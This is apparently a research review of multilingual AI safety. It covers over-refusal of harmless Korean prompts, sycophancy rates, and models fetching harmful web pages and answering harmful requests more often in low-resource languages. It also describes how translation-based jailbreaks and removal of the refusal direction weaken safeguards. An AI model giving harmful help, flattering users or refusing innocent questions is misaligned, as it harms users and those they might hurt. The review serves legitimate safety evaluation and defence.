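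Developers' overall safety rates don't show whether a gap remains, because a model can do well overall while doing badly in rare languages. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If 95% of test requests were in languages where a model responds safely 99% of the time, and 5% were in languages where it does so 70% of the time, its overall rate would still be 97.6%.

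### Why Korean sometimes lowered harm

In its main experiment, *ROK-FORTRESS* compared English with Korean and found that Korean often made models safer. Korean isn't a low-resource language, but the experiment is useful because it separates the effect of the language from the effect of the prompt's design.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, used 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. Experts had written elaborate prompts for these tasks, using devices such as role play and emotional appeals. Native speakers translated the prompts into Korean and, for about half of the tasks, also made versions that replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones.

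Each task came with a checklist of harmful details, which a panel of three models looked for in every answer. A refusal scored zero, and any other answer scored

risk = 100 × (weights of the details it contained) / (weights of all details on the list)

The weights ran from 1 for generic information to 3 for details that would directly enable serious harm. On a checklist with items weighted 3, 2 and 1, an answer scores 50 if it contains only the last two.

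Translating the prompts into Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average across 14 models. Moving the scene to Korea lowered it by about 4 more points. On tasks not tied to any country, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English.

How the prompts were written explains much of this result, which looks like the opposite of mismatched generalization. Their writers had refined them by repeatedly testing them on American models, so they suited English wording and American settings. Translation probably made some of the tricks less effective. To check, Lee and colleagues reduced every task to a request of one or two plain sentences and counted how often each model complied.

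On these direct requests, the average difference in compliance between Korean and English was close to zero because differences in opposite directions offset each other. The five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English. The five general-purpose open models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. Of the four models from Korean companies, two complied much less often in Korean and two complied about equally in both languages.

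The open models therefore behaved as mismatched generalization predicts when given direct requests instead of elaborate prompts. On MultiJail, however, four of the same five models were slightly safer in low-resource languages. One possible reason is that the direct requests were new, whereas the MultiJail prompts could have been in the models' training data. The two tests also measure different things, since a response can comply with a request without containing anything unsafe.

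Every harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and the closed models' greater caution led them to refuse more of these harmless prompts in Korean as well.

| Share of prompts refused | Closed models, harmful | Closed models, harmless | Open models, harmful | Open models, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean translation | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
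| Korean with a Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

In the closed models, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 7 points from the first row to the last, and refusals of harmless ones rose by 7.7. The difference between the two refusal rates stayed at about 54 points throughout, so by this measure the models were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Korean. But they were twice as likely to refuse a Korean user's innocent question about a sensitive subject.

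More frequent refusals only partly explain the lower risk scores. When Lee and colleagues excluded all refusals, 12 models still gave significantly less harmful detail in Korean. Either the prompts had become less effective or the models gave less useful help in Korean, and the experiment can't show which.

The researchers also describe a failure that depends more on a rare subject than on language. Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving a well-known militant group, but when a request with the same structure involved a Korean criminal network, it treated the request as material for fiction. Safety training probably included many examples like the first and few like the second. The case isn't typical, since Korean settings lowered the risk on average, but it shows that safeguards can miss inputs in any language.

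### When the model can fetch web pages

Most safety tests cover only what a model writes. Many models now also take actions, such as calling a tool to fetch a web page, and a refusal learned for written answers may not extend to these actions. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested the tool call and the answer that follows it separately in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*.

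Ten models received 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request named a web page whose content directly helped with the harmful task. The model was instructed in English to consider whether fetching the page was appropriate and safe, then decided whether to fetch it. If it did, it read the text and wrote an answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful.

The table shows the share of requests for which models fetched the page and, among those, the share of answers that were harmful. The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The closed models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, all from 2025.

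| Models | Language of the request | Page fetched | Harmful answer after fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | English | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 75.6% | 58.4% |
| | Lower-resource | 92.1% | 52.7% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | English | 33.1% | 56.0% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 41.0% | 64.2% |
| | Lower-resource | 39.9% | 62.8% |
| Closed | English | 39.1% | 46.5% |
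| | Chinese and Hindi | 43.7% | 67.2% |
| | Lower-resource | 70.9% | 60.7% |

Every group of models fetched pages more often for harmful requests in other languages than in English. Across all ten models, the average rate rose from 46.9% to 67.4%. The closed models were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. A general readiness to use the tool therefore doesn't explain the increase.

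After the page arrived, the closed models gave harmful answers more often outside English, while the smallest models gave them less often. A separate comprehension test suggests that the smallest models often didn't understand the requests outside English. Asked to summarise in English what each request was for, they succeeded with 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. The two other groups, whose models were larger, mostly understood the requests, with success rates of 60.1% to 94.7%, and answered more of them.

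Nawal and colleagues also used a model to sort the answers that counted as harmless. The requests were in English, but the models had to answer in the language of the page. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% of the smallest models' harmless answers were real refusals, while 79.2% cited the language as the obstacle or were unusable. For the closed models, at least three quarters of the harmless answers were refusals in each of the four languages tested.

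The experiment separates the languages of the request, the page and the answer. Translating only the page had no consistent effect on harm. When the closed models had to answer in the language of the page instead of English, the share of their answers that were harmful rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Nearly all of the increase came in Chinese and Hindi. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to reply in English. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on the language the model is about to write in, and not only on the language of the request.

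The closed models both fetched a page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of requests in English and for between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. That gap is much larger than most closed models showed on MultiJail. But these models had a helpful source to draw on, some of the languages have less text than any in MultiJail, and 80 of the 296 requests concerned copyright, a milder kind of harm. These models are also older than the best ones Lee and colleagues tested.

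Translation errors don't seem to explain the main result. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that had passed the strictest check of meaning, models still fetched pages 23.3 points more often than in English, compared with 27.5 points for the full set. But models both translated the requests and checked the translations, and no native speaker reviewed them.

In another test, four closed models received harmful requests without a web address and had to choose what to fetch. They called the tool for 14.9% of requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages. Tests that cover only written answers will miss part of the risk as systems that act for their users become more common.

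### Agreeing with the user

Safety training also aims to prevent sycophancy, in which a model endorses false or dangerous opinions just because the user holds them. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters for it in 38 languages, on 33 topics from entertainment to illegal activities.

The models wrote nothing. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one response that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how probable the model found each:

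score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Dividing by n keeps longer responses from scoring lower just because of their length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing response had the higher score. The last column of the table covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

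| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The most informative case is Sarvam-M, which an Indian company trained for Indian languages, including several in the low-resource group. Its rate in that group was as low as in high-resource languages, but it was nearly three times as high in languages almost absent from training. Because both results come from the same model, the contrast is good evidence that training on a language matters.

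Shah and colleagues also credit the tokenizer, because rates tended to be higher in languages that need many tokens per word, a pattern they call causal. But Sarvam-M has both a tokenizer that suits Indian scripts and more training text in Indian languages, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Studies of tokens per word and accuracy have the same problem.

Much of the rise in measured sycophancy could also reflect misunderstanding rather than a greater willingness to agree. The researchers had the models choose between two responses so that clumsy writing wouldn't distort the scores, but a model still has to read the prompt and both responses. A model that understood nothing and chose at random would agree with the user half the time. In the languages almost absent from training, the six models agreed 48% of the time on average.

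The results by topic also suggest that the models may not have understood the prompts. Qwen 2.5's rate of agreement rose by 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on dangerous ones between high-resource languages and those almost absent from training, and most of the other models showed a similarly even rise. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to give extra protection where it matters most, but a model that can't identify a prompt's topic can't treat dangerous topics differently. In some of these languages, several models agreed with more than 70% of the dangerous prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the wording of the prepared responses could still have favoured one of them. Adding questions with one obviously correct answer in the same languages would show how often the models understood the prompts.

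## How safety across languages is measured, and what distorts the results

Nearly every study of safety across languages follows the same steps. Researchers translate a set of harmful requests, usually written in English, into the languages they want to test and send each version to a model. A judge, usually another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe, and the researchers compare the share of unsafe responses across languages. An error at any step can create a difference between two languages that has nothing to do with the model's safeguards, or hide a real one.

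### Translating the requests

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers reviewed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues built. Native speakers had also produced the 945 translations, but the reviewers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as one about warming the car up. The judge labelled 57% of the responses to this harmless question unsafe.

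Translation errors can also make a model look safer than it is. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports that, in tests with African languages, poor translation limits how often jailbreaks succeed, so a low success rate need not mean strong safeguards. Something besides translation also affected the paper's main comparison, because success rose in English too, where nothing was translated.

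An accurate translation of a test request may still refer to American institutions or customs that mean little to speakers of the other language. Some researchers therefore adapt the requests to local settings, but this does not consistently raise or lower the failure rate. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, exposed more failures with adapted requests than with direct translations. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), local versions of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, lowered attack success for five of seven leading open models and raised it for the other two.

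The English originals can be flawed too. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how harmful the MultiJail prompts looked, and it classed 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. One prompt is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's own credit card details. A model that refuses such a question is scored as safe even though it has over-refused.

### Responses that make no sense

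Most tests have only two labels, so the judge has to count an incoherent or off-topic response as either safe or unsafe.

A model that handles a language poorly can look safe if the judge counts its failed answers as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the attack success rate of Aya 101, an older multilingual model, was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The model scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba, so it probably failed to understand most of the harmful requests. Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. In *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to requests that would shift power from some people to others, two models appeared to refuse 86% and 48% of requests in Swahili, compared with 8% and 18% in English. Their Swahili output was unusable, and the researchers left both models out of the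 comparison between languages.

*TukaBench* avoids the problem by using three labels, so that

attack success rate + deflection rate + refusal rate = 100%

Deflection covers misunderstandings and answers that miss the point. The extra label shows that some models with a low attack success rate in African languages also refuse less often there than in English. They fail to engage with many of the requests.

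Marx and Dunaiski also used three labels when they tested seven models with single translated requests. Language clearly affected which label a response received, but when they compared harmful responses with all others combined, the differences between languages were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language therefore had a clearer effect on whether responses made sense than on whether they were harmful. However, the test used only 47 requests, so it could have missed a moderate difference in harm.

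### Judging responses in many languages

A judge makes two kinds of error: it misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. The measured rate of harm is therefore

measured rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the true share of harmful responses, d is the share of harmful responses that the judge detects, and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful in both English and Swahili. If the judge detects 95% of the harmful responses in English and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 10.4%. If it detects 70% in Swahili and wrongly flags 8%, the measured rate is 14.2%. The measured rates differ by 3.8 percentage points even though the model is equally safe in both languages.

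The choice of judging method can matter far more than that. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) compared judgments of the same responses in the original language and after machine translation into English. One model's attack success rate in Yoruba was 41.9% when the responses were judged in Yoruba and 14.3% when they were judged in translation. The comparison doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the judge may have misread the Yoruba or the translation may have lost harmful details.

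The best evidence on how judge models compare with human annotators comes from a joint test in 2025 by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A judge model and human annotators both labelled the responses, and the human label decided the result.

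The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and people |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of text in a language doesn't explain this order, since disagreement was highest in Japanese and low in Swahili. Part of the variation may come from the annotators, because each institute labelled its own languages, often with few people, and some may have been stricter than others. The prompt sets also differed. The Cantonese set had no jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English set that included them.

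The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge tended to accept these because of the warning. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. The annotators noted that models avoided saying no directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would be impolite. Judging also requires knowledge of local circumstances. One request was meant to test for copyright violations using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites similar findings from a study of 28 languages, where judge models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as subtle insults.

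The institutes measured the share of responses that were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and in every language it was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

If a response must be relevant to count as acceptable, the results mix ability with safety, because a harmless but meaningless response can fail. One Telugu response to a question about a person in Yokohama drifted into English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for such cases. They ran the test only once per language, on models from 2024, so the exercise is more useful for its lessons about method than as a measure of current safety.

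### Separating the causes of a failure

When a model gives an unsafe response in Swahili, the model may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard for every model to handle, Swahili may weaken refusals whatever the request, or something may go wrong with that particular request in Swahili. An attack success rate combines these causes in one number.

Zhang and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, separated them with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In this case the models take the exam, and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

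P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when the two sums in brackets are equal and a higher value when the first is larger.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
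| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | How much harder this language makes requests for all models | Language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there.

In an example with illustrative values, a language model has θ = 2.0 and a request has β = 0.4 and α = 1.5. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(1.5 × 1.6) = σ(2.4), or about 92%. In a second language with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2, it falls to σ(1.5 × 1.1) = σ(1.65), or 84%, if the request causes no special trouble there (τ = 0). If τ = 0.9, the probability is σ(1.5 × 0.2) = σ(0.3), or 57%. An attack success rate would show only that failures rose from 8% to 43%. Most of that rise comes from τ, which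 is specific to this request in this language, and this suggests checking the translation before retraining the language model.

The responses alone can't determine all these values. If γ for Swahili rose by 0.5 and τ fell by 0.5 for every Swahili request, the predicted probabilities would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other 275, they assumed τ was near zero unless there was good evidence against it in the data. The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the method. In simulations that resembled the real data, 2.5% to 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, depending on how many prompts really differed in difficulty between languages.

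Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of them at four levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two grades as safe.

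When the researchers left out one language and predicted its results from the others, the equation distinguished safe from unsafe outcomes well, with an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a new family of models, however, the equation did slightly worse (0.834) than looking up how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language (0.863).

### Models that fail most in English

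In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe responses most often in English, the reverse of what earlier studies would suggest. This count makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because the 22 consist of all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was only about 3% overall, so the ranking of languages for DeepSeek probably depends on a few prompts.

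The reversal is large in Grok. Across its configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. In the configurations without reasoning, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%.

Grok may have seemed safer in other languages because it did not understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues had another model flag responses that showed Grok had not understood the language. It flagged 2.2% of responses in the three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Leaving these out changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English remained 6 to 10 points higher than in each of the three. The check rules out obvious incomprehension, but any response that engaged with the content passed, including a harmless answer to a dangerous request that the model had misread as a milder one.

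Another possible explanation is that the prompts work best in their original language, as Lee and colleagues found with elaborate English prompts translated into Korean. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared in XSafety, a second multilingual test made in a different way. English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations in XSafety. The first test also had 22 such configurations, but the XSafety group included eight more from OpenAI and eight fewer from Grok. The choice of prompts therefore affects which models show a reversal. XSafety also relies on translation, so it can't rule out that translation weakens some prompts.

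*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) similarly reports that English was the safest of ten languages for open models but among the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet. It's fairly clear that some models are less safe in English on these tests. Nobody has yet shown why, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

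### How much translation explains, and why one run is not enough

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the part of a request's difficulty that is specific to one language. Better translations went with slightly smaller values of τ (a correlation of about −0.10).

That figure probably understates the role of translation. Zhang and colleagues measured quality with automatic scores, which agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings (average correlations of 0.09 to 0.29), and a noisy measure lowers any correlation. The native speakers' ratings predicted τ no better, but 89% of the translations they checked had no notable problem, which left few bad translations to show an effect. Bad translation could still matter a lot, since the average τ was 0.58 for translations with the two lowest ratings and 0.13 for those with the two highest.

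A single prompt can distort conclusions about a category of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps tend to involve physical crimes, with theft at the top. But one question, about hot-wiring a car, accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest, the average τ for theft is 4.0. Without those seven, it would be about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm. Weapons still rank fairly high, so the pattern for physical crimes may be real, but the evidence for ranking theft first is weak.

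Native speakers also looked at 30 requests with large gaps and perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. The sample is too small to show how often culture causes the gap.

Models also responded less consistently to repeated requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all ten responses to a request get the same label and highest when they split evenly between safe and unsafe. Entropy and the share of requests with mixed results were both higher in low-resource languages and lowest in English.

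A single run is therefore least reliable in the languages where researchers most need a good measurement. If a model responds unsafely to a request 20% of the time, one run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have only an 11% chance. The safety institutes' joint test used one run per language, as do many smaller studies.

The judge model is another source of error. Three judge models agreed most in Korean (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and least in Javanese (0.66). Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the measured unsafe rate of one Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 6.6% to 9.7%. These changes are larger than many of the gaps between languages that recent studies report.

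### Seventy-nine languages

MultiJail covers ten languages and leaves out nearly all of the world's low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual testing, described the set-up in an earlier account of the project, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025). It took prompts from five public datasets, translated them with commercial software and checked samples by hand. An automated grader labelled more than 210,000 responses, or about 266 prompts per model and language.

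Migone measured how often a model that responds safely to a request in English responds unsafely to its translation:

bypass rate = requests with a safe English response and an unsafe translated one / requests with a safe English response

If a model responds safely to 80 of 100 requests in English, and 24 of those 80 get an unsafe response in another language, the bypass rate for that language is 24/80, or 30%. The 20 requests that failed in English don't count, because translation can't have caused those failures. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

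These rates are high, but the fairest baseline for them is a second English run rather than zero, especially for models whose responses vary a lot. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of responding unsafely to any request in any language, so its safeguards are equally good everywhere. Of the requests it happened to answer safely in English, it would still answer 10% unsafely in the second language. Asking the same questions twice in English would give the same "bypass rate".

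Some language families had much higher bypass rates than others, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. Migone warns that the families with high bypass rates also tended to be those for which the translation software produced defective text, so the shared pattern could reflect bad translations, weak safeguards or both. But the effect of each language family also differed between models, and these differences remained significant after every control that Migone applied. All the models received the same translations, so translation quality alone can't explain the differences. The models may still have differed in how they handled garbled text, which is not quite the same as having stronger or weaker safeguards.

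The study gives no reliable ranking of the models. Migone calculated the bypass rate with three versions of the English condition, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. In an invented example of how this can happen, model A responds safely to 90 of 100 requests in English, and model B to 60 of the same 90.

| Requests that count | Model A | Model B |
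|---|---|---|
| Those each model answered safely in English | 27 of 90 fail (30%) | 15 of 60 fail (25%) |
| Those both models answered safely in English | 12 of 60 fail (20%) | 15 of 60 fail (25%) |

Model B looks better in the first row only because the 30 requests it failed in English don't count against it. They do count against model A, which failed them more often than the others. A buyer who compared the two models by bypass rate could choose either one, depending on a detail of how the rate was calculated.

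### Why studies disagree

Studies of recent models report anything from no gap between languages to bypass rates above 40%. The results differ partly because the studies test different languages. The low-resource languages in MultiJail are widely spoken, whereas Migone's 78 languages probably include many that have much less text and receive less attention. A model could therefore show small gaps on MultiJail and large ones in those languages.

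Translating harmful prompts can make attacks more successful on one model and less successful on another, so results from one model may not hold for others. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, translating HarmBench raised the attack success rate of the open model Olmo from 0% to 13.7%, but Llama was most vulnerable in English.

The measured effect of language also depends on the task. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested whether three models, acting as agents, would carry out harmful tasks over several turns of conversation in English and six other languages. Compared with English, GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of the six, Gemini 3 Flash was more susceptible in three, and Qwen3-Next was less susceptible in two. Nawal and colleagues, whose agents only had to decide whether to fetch a harmful page, found a much more consistent effect of language. The required answer format can also change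 the results. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a test in 12 Indian languages in which prompts that demanded a fixed data format produced more refusals without preventing harmful answers.

Finally, studies divide by different things. GPT-4's responses in the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tested in 2023, for example, yield several different failure rates:

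| How failures count | Rate |
|---|---|
| Answered, as a share of all requests | 35% |
| Answered, leaving out unclear responses | 62% |
| Not refused | 79% |
| Answered in at least one of four languages | 79% |

The last two figures agree only by coincidence. Later papers often quote the final one as if it were the rate for a typical request. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful requests in six languages, after dropping 25 that turned out to measure ability instead of safety. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. The paper suggests that better multilingual safety training explains the difference from GPT-4's 79%. But 9.3% is an average over single requests, while 79% is the share of requests for which at least one of four attempts in different languages succeeded. The closest comparable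 figure for GPT-4 is 35%, though it comes from different requests and languages and a different kind of model.

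## What happens inside a model when it fails to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognise the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened, but the fix depends on it. The model has to learn to recognise harm in Swahili in the first case, but may only need a stronger link between recognition and refusal in the second.

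A third possibility is that the model misunderstands the request, but this tends to make answers less harmful. In Nawal and colleagues' web-page experiment, leaving out copyright, when the smallest models had not understood requests in lower-resource languages, their rate of harmful answers fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in those languages. For requests they had understood, the rate stayed about level, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in lower-resource languages.

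### Harmfulness as a direction

To tell the explanations apart, researchers examine a model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. They give the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and record the activation at one layer for the last token of each prompt, when the model has processed the whole request. They then average each set and subtract one mean from the other:

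v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the mean activations, and dividing by the length of the difference makes v one unit long. The vector v is the harmfulness direction, which points from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful one. A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activation h onto that direction:

score = h · v

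If harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) did this in English. Removing a single direction from the activations stopped models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

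That paper called its vector the refusal direction, although it too is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Later work distinguishes the refusal direction from the harmfulness direction. *HARC* (2026) takes the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's request and the refusal direction from the tokens that follow it, and finds that the two differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Other studies use the two names for nearly the same calculation, so results reported under different names can be more similar than they appear.

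### An example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how a model could recognise harm without refusing. Suppose harmful English prompts have a mean activation of (4, 4) and harmless ones a mean of (1, 0). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6, and the average harmless one scores 0.6. Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 3.

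Four prompts in a low-resource language have these activations:

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | Answers |
| Harmful B | (3, 1) | 2.6 | Answers |
| Harmless A | (0, 0) | 0.0 | Answers |
| Harmless B | (1, −1) | −0.2 | Answers |

Both harmful prompts score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUC (the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher) is 1. But the model refuses none of the prompts, because every score is below the threshold of 3. Lowering the threshold to 1 would fix this, as would adding 1.5v to each activation, which raises every score by 1.5 and takes only the harmful prompts above 3.

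If harmful prompt B scored −0.1 instead, the AUC would be 0.75. No threshold would sort all four prompts correctly, because any threshold low enough to make the model refuse B would also make it refuse harmless prompt A. The model would then have to learn to represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts better.

### A shared direction with blurred groups

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to create a dataset called PolyRefuse. The refusal directions they found were roughly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction weakened refusals in every language, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse every harmful request in most languages, but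 in Yoruba it still failed to refuse 28% of them, down from 58%.

The researchers attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is a prompt's average distance from prompts of its own kind and b is its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The mean over all prompts is close to 1 for two distinct groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

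| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette | Llama 3.1 8B, not refused | Gemma 2 9B, silhouette | Gemma 2 9B, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the highest silhouette score in each model, but poor separation doesn't explain the largest failure. Llama separates harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it fails to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The silhouette score is an imperfect measure of recognition because it counts distances in every dimension, so differences in topic or wording can lower it even when a single direction separates the two groups perfectly.

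Wang and colleagues also found that the activations of harmful requests the models answered lay between those of refused requests and those of harmless ones. When they shifted the activations of answered requests towards those of refused ones, the models refused nearly all of the requests. This shows that a request's position in activation space affects refusal, but it fits both explanations. The model may be unable to classify a request in the middle, or it may classify the request correctly but with a score too low to trigger a refusal.

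### Recognisable harm below the threshold

Aziz and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They studied the three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose refusal rate fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Using PolyRefuse extended to 23 languages, they computed one direction for each model from ten high-resource languages. This direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst cases.

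Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, as in the two-dimensional example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and the researchers had to add more of it for languages in lower resource tiers.

They used this finding to build a gate that decides when to intervene:

1. It measures each prompt's activation along directions taken from the ten high-resource languages.
2. A simple classifier turns these measurements into one score. The researchers calibrate its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
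3. If the score is above the threshold, the gate adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its answer. Otherwise it removes the direction, to limit over-refusal.

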